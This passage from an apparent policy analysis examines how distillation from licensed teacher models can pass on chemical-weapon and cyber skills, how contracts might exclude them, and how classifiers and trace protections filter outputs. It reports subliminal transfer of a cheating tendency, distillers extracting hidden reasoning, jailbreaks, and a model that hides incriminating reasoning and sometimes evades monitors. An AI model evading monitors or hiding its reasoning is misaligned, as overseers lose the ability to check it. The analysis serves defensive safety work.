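| Subject of the teacher's answers | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Organic synthesis (harmless compounds) | 33.7% |
| Organic chemistry other than synthesis | 28.6% |
| Biology | 16.9% |
| Inorganic chemistry | 11.2% |
| Inorganic synthesis | 7.4% |

Kaunismaa and colleagues find this pattern somewhat promising for defenders, since it suggests that a provider could reduce the effect by withholding only one area of harmless chemistry. The pattern also counts against the students having merely copied the teacher's style, because the inorganic chemistry answers looked much the same but taught the students much less. But biology still had half the effect of organic synthesis. It also had a larger effect than inorganic chemistry, which is odd if only closeness of subject matters. The standard errors are 3 to 5 points,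 so the order of the bottom three rows could easily be chance.

The range of harmless chemistry involved is also wide. The researchers repeated the experiment on a version of Claude whose classifiers refused 99.92% of their harmless synthesis questions but let through questions about everyday manufacturing. A student trained on those answers recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for one trained on answers from an unguarded model. The researchers write that to prevent this, a provider would have to block the chemistry of making soap or cheese. A drug company could hardly use a teacher with such restrictions.

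The teacher's strength mattered even more than the subject. When Claude 4 Opus, a later model, supplied the harmless answers, the same Llama student recovered 71.1% of the original gap, more than it did from the weaker teacher's lessons about weapons. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so a licensor shouldn't treat any of these percentages as an upper limit.

The direction of the effect is fairly secure because it appeared in all four students, but there are also good reasons to discount the percentages. The study covers eight tasks in one field, and it graded written instructions without testing them in a laboratory. The novice trial in biology showed that good written answers can be a poor guide to laboratory performance. The grader was a language model. It agreed with human specialists on which of two answers was better 88% of the time, but always choosing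 the longer answer would have scored 72%. It also missed about half of the mistakes that the researchers had planted in good answers, and in this kind of chemistry a single mistake can ruin the whole procedure. An older grading method, which counted technical keywords, put the recovery for Llama 3.3 70B at 61.5%, but it caught only a tenth of the planted mistakes.

It is also unclear whether the students learned new chemistry or became better at using chemistry from their earlier training. The second possibility is worse for a licensor, because filtering the teacher's outputs cannot remove knowledge a student already has.

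### Offensive skills from ordinary coding

In cyber, ordinary programming is the harmless material closest to the dangerous subject, and a large share of customers will want it. In *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026), OpenAI warned that a model trained on many benign coding and defensive outputs may learn skills that also apply to attacks. While arguing for protecting reasoning traces, OpenAI described an internal study of how cyber ability passes from teacher to student.

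Every training run began from the same pretrained student and used data from a teacher's work on programming and defensive security. One version learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries, and tool interactions that users normally see. The other learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces. Both went through fine-tuning on this material and then reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

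After fine-tuning, the student trained on exact traces usually did better on cyber benchmarks than the student trained on summaries. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the fullest press account, after reinforcement learning it stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing tested. With less computing, the student trained on summaries did better.

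Other accounts leave out the reversal. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* carries a news-agency report that the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets", meaning when the student could do more computing per task. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes the reinforcement learning as lightweight and reports only that exact traces gave better results. If the extra training was light, more of it might have narrowed or widened the remaining gap.

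Trace length may explain the reversal. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) points out that students trained on long traces tend to write long traces themselves. A student that needs many steps may fail to finish within a small budget but do well with a large one. This is a guess, and other differences between the two students could also explain OpenAI's result.

OpenAI concluded that protecting traces may limit the transfer of cyberattack abilities. The evidence partly supports this, and the case in which traces still helped matters because an attacker with a valuable target can pay for a lot of computing. But Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that data easily available from current APIs can improve a student's reasoning as much as full hidden traces do, once the student goes through reinforcement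 learning. If this result about general reasoning also holds for cyber, a customer with ordinary outputs could get most of the benefit of the traces by doing its own reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's study isolates what exact traces add, because both students trained on coding and defensive security. It therefore does not measure the effect of excluding cyber topics. Suppose, for illustration, that a student solves 20 of 100 offensive tasks before training, 35 after training on the teacher's ordinary coding, 40 if defensive security is included, and 45 if exact traces are also included. OpenAI's comparison would measure only the last five-point gain. A licensor considering a cyber exclusion needs to know the five-point gain from defensive security, which the exclusion would remove, and especially the 15-point gain from ordinary coding, which would remain.

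Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* gives weak evidence about those 15 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed at a level similar to Claude Mythos Preview in AISI's cyber tests, and the article takes this as a sign that cyber ability rises as models improve at coding, reasoning and long independent tasks. This is a journalist's interpretation of two models' results, and it doesn't separate general improvement from the effects of any cyber training the companies gave them.

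A developer that forbids security questions can still pass on relevant skills through other uses of the teacher. Companies often have a strong model mark a weaker model's answers. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if someone asks the strong model to explain its marks in full, the explanation shows how it identifies errors and weighs different factors, and a second model can learn from this. Many security flaws are ordinary programming errors, so a teacher that explains why a customer's code crashes is also teaching how to spot some of the mistakes that intruders look for, even if the explanation never mentions security.

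### Traits in data that looks unrelated

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, they instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard replies that contain anything but numbers and train a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats far more often than it did before the training.

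The main condition in the original work was that teacher and student share a base model, meaning that both start from the same pretrained parameters. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) states the condition in just those terms. A simplified calculation shows why it matters. Let Δₜ be the small change in parameters that turned the base into the teacher, and let J record how much each output on the training prompts responds to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔₜ. A student that starts from the same base and learns to match those outputs takes a first step Δₛ = ηJᵀJΔₜ, where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together gives

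Δₜ · Δₛ = η‖JΔₜ‖² ≥ 0

so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. A student with a different base has a different J and different outputs to begin with, and the guarantee disappears.

The effect can persist even when the guarantee no longer holds. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small models on number sequences and compared them with control students whose teachers had no favourite animal. They counted the students that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control did, and measured how much higher that probability was.

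| How teacher and student were related | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same family, different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

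Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base, at least in these models, but it is usually weak without one. Among the exceptions, one student with different starting parameters and data order gained 61.1 points. Other work with larger models fits the general pattern. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers after training on a Qwen teacher's numbers, while a Llama student trained on the same numbers did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo models.

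Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect matters much in practice. LoRA reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their tests, the effect rose and then fell as they increased the number of added parameters, and vanished when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended heavily on context. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the standing instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the instructions. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all parameters, so the effect doesn't require LoRA in at least one model. Its dependence on context is still good news for licensors, because a customer's product will often run under different instructions from those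 used in training.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that the channel that carries a harmless fondness for cats can also carry skills. They trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words, a task on which the base model scored 27.3%. The teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student from the same base trained on those answers scored 59.8%, and this time plain text was enough. Students trained on answers from the base model itself didn't improve. In another experiment, a teacher inclined to cheat at computer chess produced only numbers, yet students trained on them attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

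The base model could already count letters, though badly, and unrelated text improved it, whereas the same kind of text taught it only the format of the random network's arbitrary rule, which it didn't know at all. Two tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but if this one holds more generally, a licensor should worry most about abilities that the student already has in a weak form. A student built on a modern coding model would already have some cyber skill.

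Much depends on the parameters the customer's student starts from. A customer that fine-tunes a copy of the teacher on the teacher's outputs meets the condition exactly, because the student starts with the teacher's parameters. The Information reported that Apple could fine-tune a version of Gemini, which would also meet the condition if the training data came from Gemini's outputs. Most students are smaller than their teachers, so they can't start from the same parameters. This is true even when the two models share a brand name, as the results for models of different sizes show.

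Even when the teacher and student share a base model, the calculation concerns only the difference between the base and the teacher. The student already has any biological fact that the base learned in pretraining, so that fact needs no hidden channel. The risk lies in abilities that the developer added to the teacher later, for example through reinforcement learning on security tasks. The experiments with letters and chess make such a transfer conceivable, but neither tested a biological or cyber skill.

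Two further results concern natural language, which is what a licensed customer would mostly receive. Tang and colleagues cite experiments in which preferences passed between unrelated model families through filtered prose. Prose can carry a wider range of meaning than numbers, so it is harder to filter. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, found the opposite in a commercial setting. They trained students built on an American base model with financial material from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that censors politically sensitive answers. The students improved at financial reasoning and showed no more censorship than the original base model. This is reassuring about narrow training data, but the study comes from a company that offers its own finance model. A student that learned from its own outputs reached the same financial score, so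 the Chinese teacher may have contributed little.

### Which exclusions the evidence supports

Rare specialist knowledge appears easier to withhold than skills built from ordinary coding. The random network is the clearest evidence that such knowledge can be withheld, since plain text conveyed nothing of a rule that the student had no other way to learn. Rarity gave only limited protection in the chemistry results. Chemical weapons are a highly specialised subject, but a student that had studied only harmless compounds still recovered at least a third of the gap, because much of the work is ordinary organic chemistry.

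The developer should ask how much of the dangerous task consists of steps that the customer's permitted data also teaches. A bank that wants a student for its payment software doesn't need virology, so it loses nothing when pathogen work is excluded, and there is little reason to expect the student to learn that work from code. A vaccine company needs the harmless work closest to the dangerous kind, so the same exclusion will be less effective at keeping the dangerous ability out of its student, even if the filter never makes a mistake.

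Whether a developer can withhold a capability by restricting outputs therefore doesn't depend simply on whether the capability is biological or cyber. The details of an unrepaired flaw in one company's software are arbitrary facts, and a developer can keep them from a student by keeping them out of the outputs, at least until someone publishes them. The general skill of finding such flaws is harder to withhold this way. Biology also has general skills, such as recognising why an experiment failed, which a student could practise on harmless experiments.

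The cyber half of the claim rests mainly on this overlap with programming, which OpenAI's study does not quantify. The claim may be too pessimistic, because breaking into a hardened browser takes obscure knowledge of how that browser manages memory, and a student that had learned only everyday programming might not have it. A developer could test this by training one copy of a student on its teacher's coding outputs and another on the same outputs without the security material, then comparing both with a copy given no such training on offensive tasks. The biological version would train one copy on harmless virology and another on a more distant science. The chemistry results suggest that the virology student would do better on the dangerous tasks, but they give no reliable estimate of how much better.

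## How the exclusion can be written into a contract

No known teacher licence contains a biological or cyber exclusion to copy, so a licensor would probably start from developers' published terms on misuse and on training with their models' outputs. It would have to add a good deal, because those terms contain almost nothing about which capabilities a student model may have.

### Published terms on training with outputs

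Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern its API, forbid customers to use the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Anthropic can approve exceptions. A help page, Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, lists non-competing students that customers may train, such as classifiers, summarisers and search tools. It prohibits general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended text generation. The page is not quite consistent, because it also prohibits using outputs as "training targets", the answers a student learns to reproduce, which is how most people would train a summariser.

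OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement bans customers from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products. The two exceptions allow customers to train models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute or sell those models, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service. The current agreement is dated 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. A version for American government customers, which OpenAI agreed in April 2026, keeps the ban in the same words. Google's terms for Gemini also prohibit developing competing models.

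The heating firm's email drafter shows how uncertain these rules are. It isn't a classifier, so under OpenAI's agreement the firm would have to argue that a model for boiler faults doesn't compete with OpenAI. Anthropic might call it a text generator, though replies about boilers are not very open-ended.

Open-weight licences can be more permissive. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.1 lets people train other models on Llama's outputs, provided the name of any such model they distribute begins with "Llama". The accompanying policy prohibits uses connected with biological weapons or creating malware, but someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore it without Meta noticing.

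### Protecting the market and preventing harm

None of these restrictions on training depends on whether the student would be dangerous. Anthropic justifies its restriction partly on the grounds that a student lacks Claude's safety measures and Anthropic can't monitor its use, and partly on the grounds that customers shouldn't use Claude to build direct competitors. But the restriction applies according to whether the student competes with Claude. It prohibits a general chatbot with no knowledge of virology, but might permit a small model that predicts which changes to a virus would defeat a vaccine, because that model could count as a classifier.

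Rules on preventing harm are in separate usage policies. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* prohibit customers from using its services for developing weapons, "including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), or for "malicious or abusive cyber activity". Anthropic's terms also incorporate a usage policy.

Usage policies restrict what people do, so a vaccine company that trains a student model on virology doesn't break a rule against developing weapons, even if the student could later help someone else make one. OpenAI's agreement also applies its policies only to the use of its services and of "Customer Content", which means what the customer sends and what OpenAI's services return. The policies therefore don't cover answers that the student later generates.

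A teacher licence widens this gap because it must permit the training that the ban on competing models forbids. If a developer grants this permission but leaves the rest of its standard contract unchanged, it gives up its main control over the training of other models, and the remaining misuse rules barely cover the student model.

In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that government policy should keep the two aims apart. He thinks concern about dangerous capabilities could justify strong measures, but that policymakers should first find out how much distillation spreads those capabilities. As a reason for doubt, he notes that DeepSeek is still among China's strongest developers, although Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges with Claude to it, compared with 13 million to MiniMax. The chemistry experiments on harmless outputs show that dangerous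 skills can transfer, which answers part of his question, but they don't show how much this has mattered in practice.

Separating market protection from safety exclusions is also useful in a contract. A developer can reasonably waive its market protection for anyone who pays enough, but it shouldn't waive a safety exclusion at any price. Mixed motives are a problem in cyber, where OpenAI sells a specialised security model, so excluding all security work from a teacher licence would also keep a rival out of that market. One way to sort the clauses is to ask whether the developer would still want a given term if the customer sold nothing that competed with it.

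### Six ways to define the exclusion

A contract can define what it withholds in at least six ways, which make different demands on the customer.

| The exclusion is defined by | What the customer must do | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Keep listed subjects out of its prompts and training data | A search of the logs or the training set finds the subject |
| Task | Avoid requesting or training on examples of a listed task | A specialist who samples the logs finds the task performed |
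| The student's measured ability | Test the student and keep it under an agreed score | The customer, the developer or an outside tester gets a higher score |
| The customer's purpose | Use the student only for the stated product or research | The product, its marketing or internal records reveal another use |
| The kind of output supplied | Work with what it receives and not try to extract more | The logs contain prompts designed to extract hidden reasoning |
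| Later use of the student | Keep to limits on who may run, sell or retrain it | The weights appear on a download site, or the student in an unapproved product |

An exclusion defined by subject is the easiest to write, but it matches the capabilities being withheld least well. A ban on "cybersecurity" could stop even a web developer from asking how to store passwords safely. A subject clause can also be too narrow. Given the results of the chemistry experiments, a customer could obey a ban on chemical weapons questions and still end up with a student model that is more capable with chemical weapons.

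Excluding a specific task, such as "writing a working exploit", targets the harm more closely and leaves the customer free to ask about passwords, encryption and most repairs. But a customer can divide the task into requests that don't individually match the exclusion. They might ask the teacher to find a flaw, explain how the program manages memory and suggest an input that makes it crash. A more detailed list of tasks closes some of these gaps, but in biology such a list is itself sensitive. The licensor would have to put it in a confidential annex and limit who reads it, even among the lawyers.

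Measured ability is the only one of the six that concerns the result, regardless of whether the student learned from the teacher's words, inferred the skill from ordinary code or already had it. But the customer learns whether it has complied only after paying for the training, and chance affects every score. If a student's true success rate is p, the measured rate on n tasks typically varies by about √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4 percentage points for a rate of 20% on 100 tasks. Suppose the contract allows 20 successes in 100. A student with a true rate of 18% would fail about one time in four, and one with a true rate of 22% would pass more than a third of the time. With 1,000 tasks and a limit of 200, both error rates fall to roughly 5 to 7%. The contract should therefore fix the number of tasks as well as the score.

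If the contract uses a general virology exam as its test, a good vaccine model would fail by scoring well, because its work requires knowledge of virology. A test of written answers may also overstate what a novice could do in a laboratory with the model's help.

A purpose limit is easy to write, but it does not change what the student can do. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use*, for a service on which customers train and fine-tune models, grant access "solely for your internal business purposes, including commercial or production purposes". Almost any company's work fits that description. A narrow purpose such as "vaccines for influenza" is too restrictive if the company wants to apply the same student to another virus. In either case, a dishonest employee or a thief who takes the weights has not agreed to the limit.

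By contrast, the developer can control which kinds of output it supplies. It can provide final answers and withhold reasoning traces, probabilities and activations, which requires little trust in the customer. Withholding traces on every subject is blunt, because a bank would lose them for its accounting questions as well as its security questions. The developer could instead withhold traces only for questions close to the excluded tasks. Even then, the experiments with reinforcement learning suggest that ordinary outputs may eventually teach a student about as much as the traces would.

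Limits on later use restrict who can reach any dangerous ability the student may have. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, provide a published example of some of these limits. They cover software that customers install on their own machines. Customers may not modify, redistribute or sublicense it, and must delete all copies when the agreement ends. The same ban on redistribution in a teacher licence would prevent a phone maker from putting its student on phones. The licence therefore has to distinguish publishing the weights from shipping them inside a product, and specify how the product must be protected against copying.

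Combining these methods works better than using any one alone. With a task definition, the customer knows beforehand what to avoid, and testing reveals abilities the student model gained in other ways. Limits on later use reduce the damage from anything both miss. A subject list alone may be enough, however, to keep pathogen work out of a bank's student model.

### Flow-down and the release of weights

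A contract normally binds only the parties to it. If a security company licenses a teacher and sells its student to a hospital, the hospital has promised the developer nothing. A flow-down clause obliges the company to impose the same restrictions on the hospital, which must impose them on anyone it supplies. OpenAI already uses a simple form of this by forbidding customers to let their end users break the restrictions. Variant, an investment firm that favours wider access to distillation, points out in *License to Distill* that a negotiated business deal gives the developer a direct counterparty that it can compel to pass restrictions on. Variant also expects such deals to stand up better in court than standard terms.

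If the security company passes a restriction on to the hospital, the developer doesn't automatically gain the right to enforce it. OpenAI's agreement states that no outsider has rights under it. If the security company used the same wording with the hospital, only the company could sue, and it might not want to upset a customer. To avoid this, the licence can require the company to give the developer its own right to enforce the restriction in each later contract.

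The term on weights should cover copying by training as well as copying of files. A customer barred from publishing its student could use that student to teach a second one, then publish the second. Unless the licence applies its restrictions to every later model trained directly or indirectly on the teacher's outputs, the customer could argue that the second student came from a different teacher.

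These duties also have to outlast the licence. Anthropic's terms list the sections that survive termination, and the section containing the ban on competing models isn't among them, although a general provision preserves whatever must survive "to fulfill its essential purpose". OpenAI's list also omits its restrictions on use. These omissions matter little for a service that stops working when access ends, but a teacher licence should state that the limits continue for as long as any copy of the student exists. Both companies also assign ownership of outputs to the customer, so a duty to delete needs to name the stored outputs. Otherwise, a customer could delete the student, keep its training data and train another one.

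### Safeguards, reports and revision

The licence can require the customer to replace the protections that stayed with the developer. A student model on the customer's servers can have a classifier and logs, while one on an offline phone can have only refusal training and perhaps a small classifier. It is better for the licence to specify a result than to name a product, which may be obsolete in a year. For example, it could require the customer to block a stated share of an agreed set of dangerous requests and answer a stated share of harmless ones. The second requirement stops the customer from meeting the first by refusing everything.

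Reporting duties in standard contracts concern the customer's account. Anthropic requires customers to tell it promptly if someone compromises their account, and to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and use of the service. For a student model, the events worth reporting are theft of the weights, a test score above the limit, and serious misuse by a user. A deadline of a few days is sensible for theft, because the developer may still be able to warn others then.

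Revision is harder to agree on. Anthropic can change its standard terms on 30 days' notice, but not retroactively. OpenAI's updates generally don't apply to order forms that both sides signed before the notice. A negotiated teacher licence would probably be like those order forms, with its terms fixed unless it included a procedure for revising them. The developer will want such a procedure because it may discover after signature that the teacher has crossed a capability threshold. The customer will fear that the developer could declare its product unsafe whenever the two had a dispute.

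A fair compromise would let the developer restrict future outputs quickly, based on evidence that it shows to an independent expert if necessary. Changes to a student already in use would take longer and begin with a new test. A customer should also be able to ask the developer to remove an exclusion once a named open-weight model performs the same task equally well.

### A model clause and three customers

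The two clauses below are illustrations and come from no company's contract. A first attempt might read:

> The Customer shall not train any model on the Teacher's outputs about pathogens or cyberattacks, and shall ensure that the Student cannot help develop a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

A vaccine developer couldn't sign this, because nearly everything it asks will concern a pathogen. A malware-detection firm needs a student that recognises attacks, so the first half would also prevent its work. A company making a general coding assistant could accept the first half but would breach the second as soon as the assistant launched, because attackers write ordinary programs too, and any useful coding model can help them.

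The repaired version replaces subjects with tasks and "cannot assist" with a test:

> (1) The Customer shall not train any model on an output that performs a Restricted Task. The Restricted Tasks are (a) designing changes that make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat, and (b) writing code that exploits a flaw, or that damages or secretly controls a computer. Analysing or repairing code that the Customer supplies is not a Restricted Task. (2) Before using the Student, and after each retraining, the Customer shall have it tested under Annex A. The Student fails if it scores above the limit and exceeds its base model's score by more than the margin. The base model is the Student before any training on the Teacher's outputs. The Customer shall delete a Student that fails in biology, and may run one that fails in cyber only on its own servers, with the safeguards in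 Annex B. (3) The Customer shall not publish the Student's weights or use the Student to train another model. It shall bind everyone it supplies with the Student to this clause. The clause continues while any copy of the Student exists. (4) The Customer shall report a failed test, serious misuse or theft of the weights within three days. The Developer may revise the Annexes on 60 days' notice, after which the Customer shall retest the Student.

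The vaccine developer can now train its student on most of its work, such as choosing which part of a virus a vaccine should target or interpreting an immune response. It may also need to predict which mutations would let the virus escape the vaccine, and an answer to that is uncomfortably close to a design for a more dangerous virus. The clause bars training on such an answer but not asking the question, so the company could ask the hosted teacher, if the AI developer's ordinary safeguards allow it, and keep the reply out of the student's training data. Its scientists would then have to go back to the teacher each time they had such a question.

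The malware-detection firm probably has a large collection of malicious programs. It can send them to the teacher, ask which are harmful and why, and train a detector on the answers. The explanations may teach the student something about attacking, which part 2 would measure. The firm does lose the ability to have the teacher write new malware to prepare the detector for attacks nobody has seen yet. If the detector returns only a label, the main danger comes from the new samples rather than from the student, so the developer could generate the samples and train the detector on its own platform without giving them to the firm. This would need a written exception to part 1.

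The coding assistant easily complies with part 1 but can fail part 2. Suppose its base model solves 20 of 100 offensive tasks, training on the teacher's ordinary code raises this to 35, and the contract sets a limit of 30 and a margin of 10. The student fails, so the company must run it on its own servers with safeguards. A company that sells an online assistant loses little, but one that promised banks an offline version cannot deliver it.

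Suppose a competitor starts from a base model that already solves 34 tasks, and its student reaches 41. The student passes because it gained only 7 points, even though it is the more capable attacker. This is defensible if the aim is to limit what the teacher adds, since the competitor had most of the ability before it signed, but harder to defend if the aim is to limit what strangers can do with the finished product. A developer that cares more about the second aim should drop the margin, apply the limit alone, and accept that some customers will fail because of the base model they chose.

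## Blocking restricted outputs before they reach the customer

As long as the developer runs the teacher on its own servers, it can block many restricted outputs before they reach the customer, as well as forbid the customer by contract to train on them. Developers already block outputs this way for ordinary users. OpenAI describes its cyber safeguards as layers: the model's own refusals, classifiers around the model, and later investigation of suspicious traffic. A licensor could apply the same layers to outputs meant for the customer's training set, although some work less well there than in conversation.

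### One request through the controls

Suppose a company licenses a teacher to build a coding assistant, on terms that let it train on repairs but not on working exploits. One of its engineers submits code that handles uploaded images and crashes on a few of them. She asks for the cause, a repair, and an image file that reproduces the crash. Programmers routinely ask for such files to check that a repair worked. An attacker would want the same file as a first step towards an exploit.

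The developer's system first confirms that the request comes from the licensed company's account and looks up which exclusions apply. It can't tell whether an engineer there or someone else with her password is typing, or what the company will do with the reply. Fraud is a bigger problem among small customers whom the developer has never met, since a company that negotiated a teacher licence is much harder to impersonate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) names educational accounts, security research programmes and startups as the routes that impostors most often exploited, and reports that Anthropic has tightened verification for all three.

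An input classifier then labels the prompt. Blocking a request at this stage takes little compute because the teacher hasn't generated anything yet. But the classifier's only input is the engineer's message and code, which look like ordinary debugging. It can't measure how much the teacher's answer will reveal. If the code came from another company's product, the prompt might not show that either.

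The request now reaches the teacher, which may refuse all or part of it. A large model can detect details that a small classifier would miss, such as a comment in the code that names a different owner. But people can write prompts, called jailbreaks, to get round refusals. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that it considers high-risk. Since GPT-5.6 it has added classifiers that work on the model's internal activations, which may reveal a subject that the wording of a prompt disguises. Another weakness of refusals in a licence is that a customer assembling training data will usually discard them as useless examples, so the student never learns to refuse.

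An output classifier checks what the teacher writes, so it can catch a working exploit that the prompt never openly requested. It could also flag the engineer's image file if the file did more than cause a crash. The classifier has to check anything the teacher sends to other software as well as the text on the screen. According to OKdiario, OpenAI's output classifiers cover the data that its models pass to tools, because hidden reasoning could leak through it. If the licence also supplies token probabilities, a text classifier isn't enough, as the experiment with the random network showed.

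If the customer has paid only for answers, the system removes the reasoning trace or replaces it with a summary. The trace may contain more about the exploit than the answer does, because the teacher may work out how an attacker could use the crash before describing only the repair in its answer. Removing the whole trace is reliable because it doesn't depend on a classifier to recognise restricted content. A summary is riskier because it could repeat the step the developer wanted to hide.

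The developer can still keep the full trace and examine it for signs of trouble, but a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour by the model itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

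Later review is the last control, and the only one that covers weeks of traffic. Reviewers might find that three of the engineer's colleagues had asked how the same program arranges its memory, which would make the image file more worrying. OpenAI has improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations, and for high-risk users it has widened the context its monitoring covers. But the customer already has the outputs by the time anyone reviews them.

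A licensor could avoid that drawback by delivering outputs in batches. A customer collecting training data can usually wait a day for them, whereas someone chatting with a model wants an answer in seconds. The licensor could use the time to run slower and more expensive classifiers, compare requests with one another, and send doubtful cases to a specialist. A service such as Amazon's Bedrock could run these checks after generating the teacher's responses and before training the student.

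### What the published tests measure

Published results cover only some of these layers. OpenAI's 91.5% is a refusal rate for the model, and its launch posts for Astra don't include a separate detection rate for the cyber classifiers. SecureBio's biology refusal rates for GPT-5.6 Sol don't measure a classifier separately either. The 99.92% figure from the chemistry experiments is for classifiers, but it measures refusals of harmless questions, so it doesn't show how well a classifier distinguishes harmless questions from dangerous ones.

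Even a published detection rate would not settle how high the rate needs to be. In 2025 Anthropic explained how it interpreted its rule that safeguards must withstand persistent attempts to misuse Claude for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It conceded that a "quantitative or precise target" was difficult to identify.

The companies have said more about reasoning traces, which distillers especially want. A model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that the customer's software receives OpenAI's hidden reasoning as an encrypted block and returns it with each new message, so OpenAI doesn't have to store it. In 2026 distillers found ways to manipulate models into writing out that reasoning in readable form, and independent researchers reported related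 weaknesses. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that nobody broke the encryption itself.

Both companies responded by tying the hidden reasoning more closely to the conversation that produced it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that returns an error if the customer has changed the earlier messages, instructions or tools, unless the customer agrees to have the affected reasoning dropped. The check applies to every API account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2, but on several other models only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. It also affects honest customers whose software shortens long conversations by rewriting the earlier part. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, introduced on 17 November, discard any reasoning that follows an edited message, and OpenAI's older models can no longer read it.

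Anthropic announced its results on 12 October. According to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract is now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", and the false positive rate is below 0.1%. It is unclear whether that rate is for requests, conversations or accounts. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so part of the drop could come from distillers switching to a method it hasn't noticed.

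On 20 November, OpenAI published the results of a controlled test that used automated attackers, built on six different models, that adapted to the system's responses. When they tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request, their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning from the current request, Asianet Newsable reports that the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. If the first pair of rates held over 16,000 attempts, successes would drop from 8,640 to 32. A test like this can measure attacks that don't appear in Anthropic's traffic counts, but it covers only the methods that OpenAI's attackers used.

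Both companies measured their own products, and neither set of figures covers biology or cyber content. A system could protect every trace and still deliver a restricted answer. Anthropic compared its new system with its biological safeguards, calling it "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons". OpenAI said more vaguely that its distillation safeguards now "align more closely" with those for biology and cybersecurity. Without a figure for the biological safeguards, a licensor can't turn either comparison into a detection rate.

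### Ten million requests

A small error rate can still produce many errors when nearly all the traffic is innocent. Suppose that a customer sends 10 million requests to the teacher and 1,000 of them are prohibited. A classifier detects 95% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. These numbers are invented, and the results would be:

| | Blocked | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
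| Prohibited requests (1,000) | 950 | 50 |
| Permitted requests (9,999,000) | 9,999 | 9,989,001 |

Fewer than one flag in eleven is correct, because permitted requests outnumber prohibited ones by almost 10,000 to one. If a specialist spent five minutes on each of the 10,949 flags, the review would take more than 900 hours. Even with that review, 50 prohibited outputs would enter the training set.

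Adding a second classifier with the same error rates reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the system blocks whatever either classifier flags, only two or three prohibited outputs get through, but the wrong flags double to about 20,000. If it blocks only what both flag, the wrong flags fall to about 10, but nearly 100 prohibited outputs get through. Both calculations assume that the classifiers make mistakes independently. Classifiers trained on similar examples tend to miss the same requests, so the real improvement would be smaller.

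A classifier's wrong flags cluster around the excluded subject, so a vaccine company would lose many of its most useful training examples. If the wrong flags fell at random, they would do less damage in training than in conversation. A customer that lost 10,000 of its 10 million examples would hardly notice, and the developer could use a much stricter classifier than it would for chat.

How much the 50 missed outputs matter depends on what they contain. One that describes an unrepaired flaw in a particular program could teach the student a fact it had no other way to learn. Ordinary examples of exploit writing would matter less, because the 50 make up only about one in 200,000 of the delivered outputs, and the student probably learns more about attacks from the millions of permitted answers about code. However, a customer that wanted the student to learn exploit writing could pick out those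 50 and train on them repeatedly.

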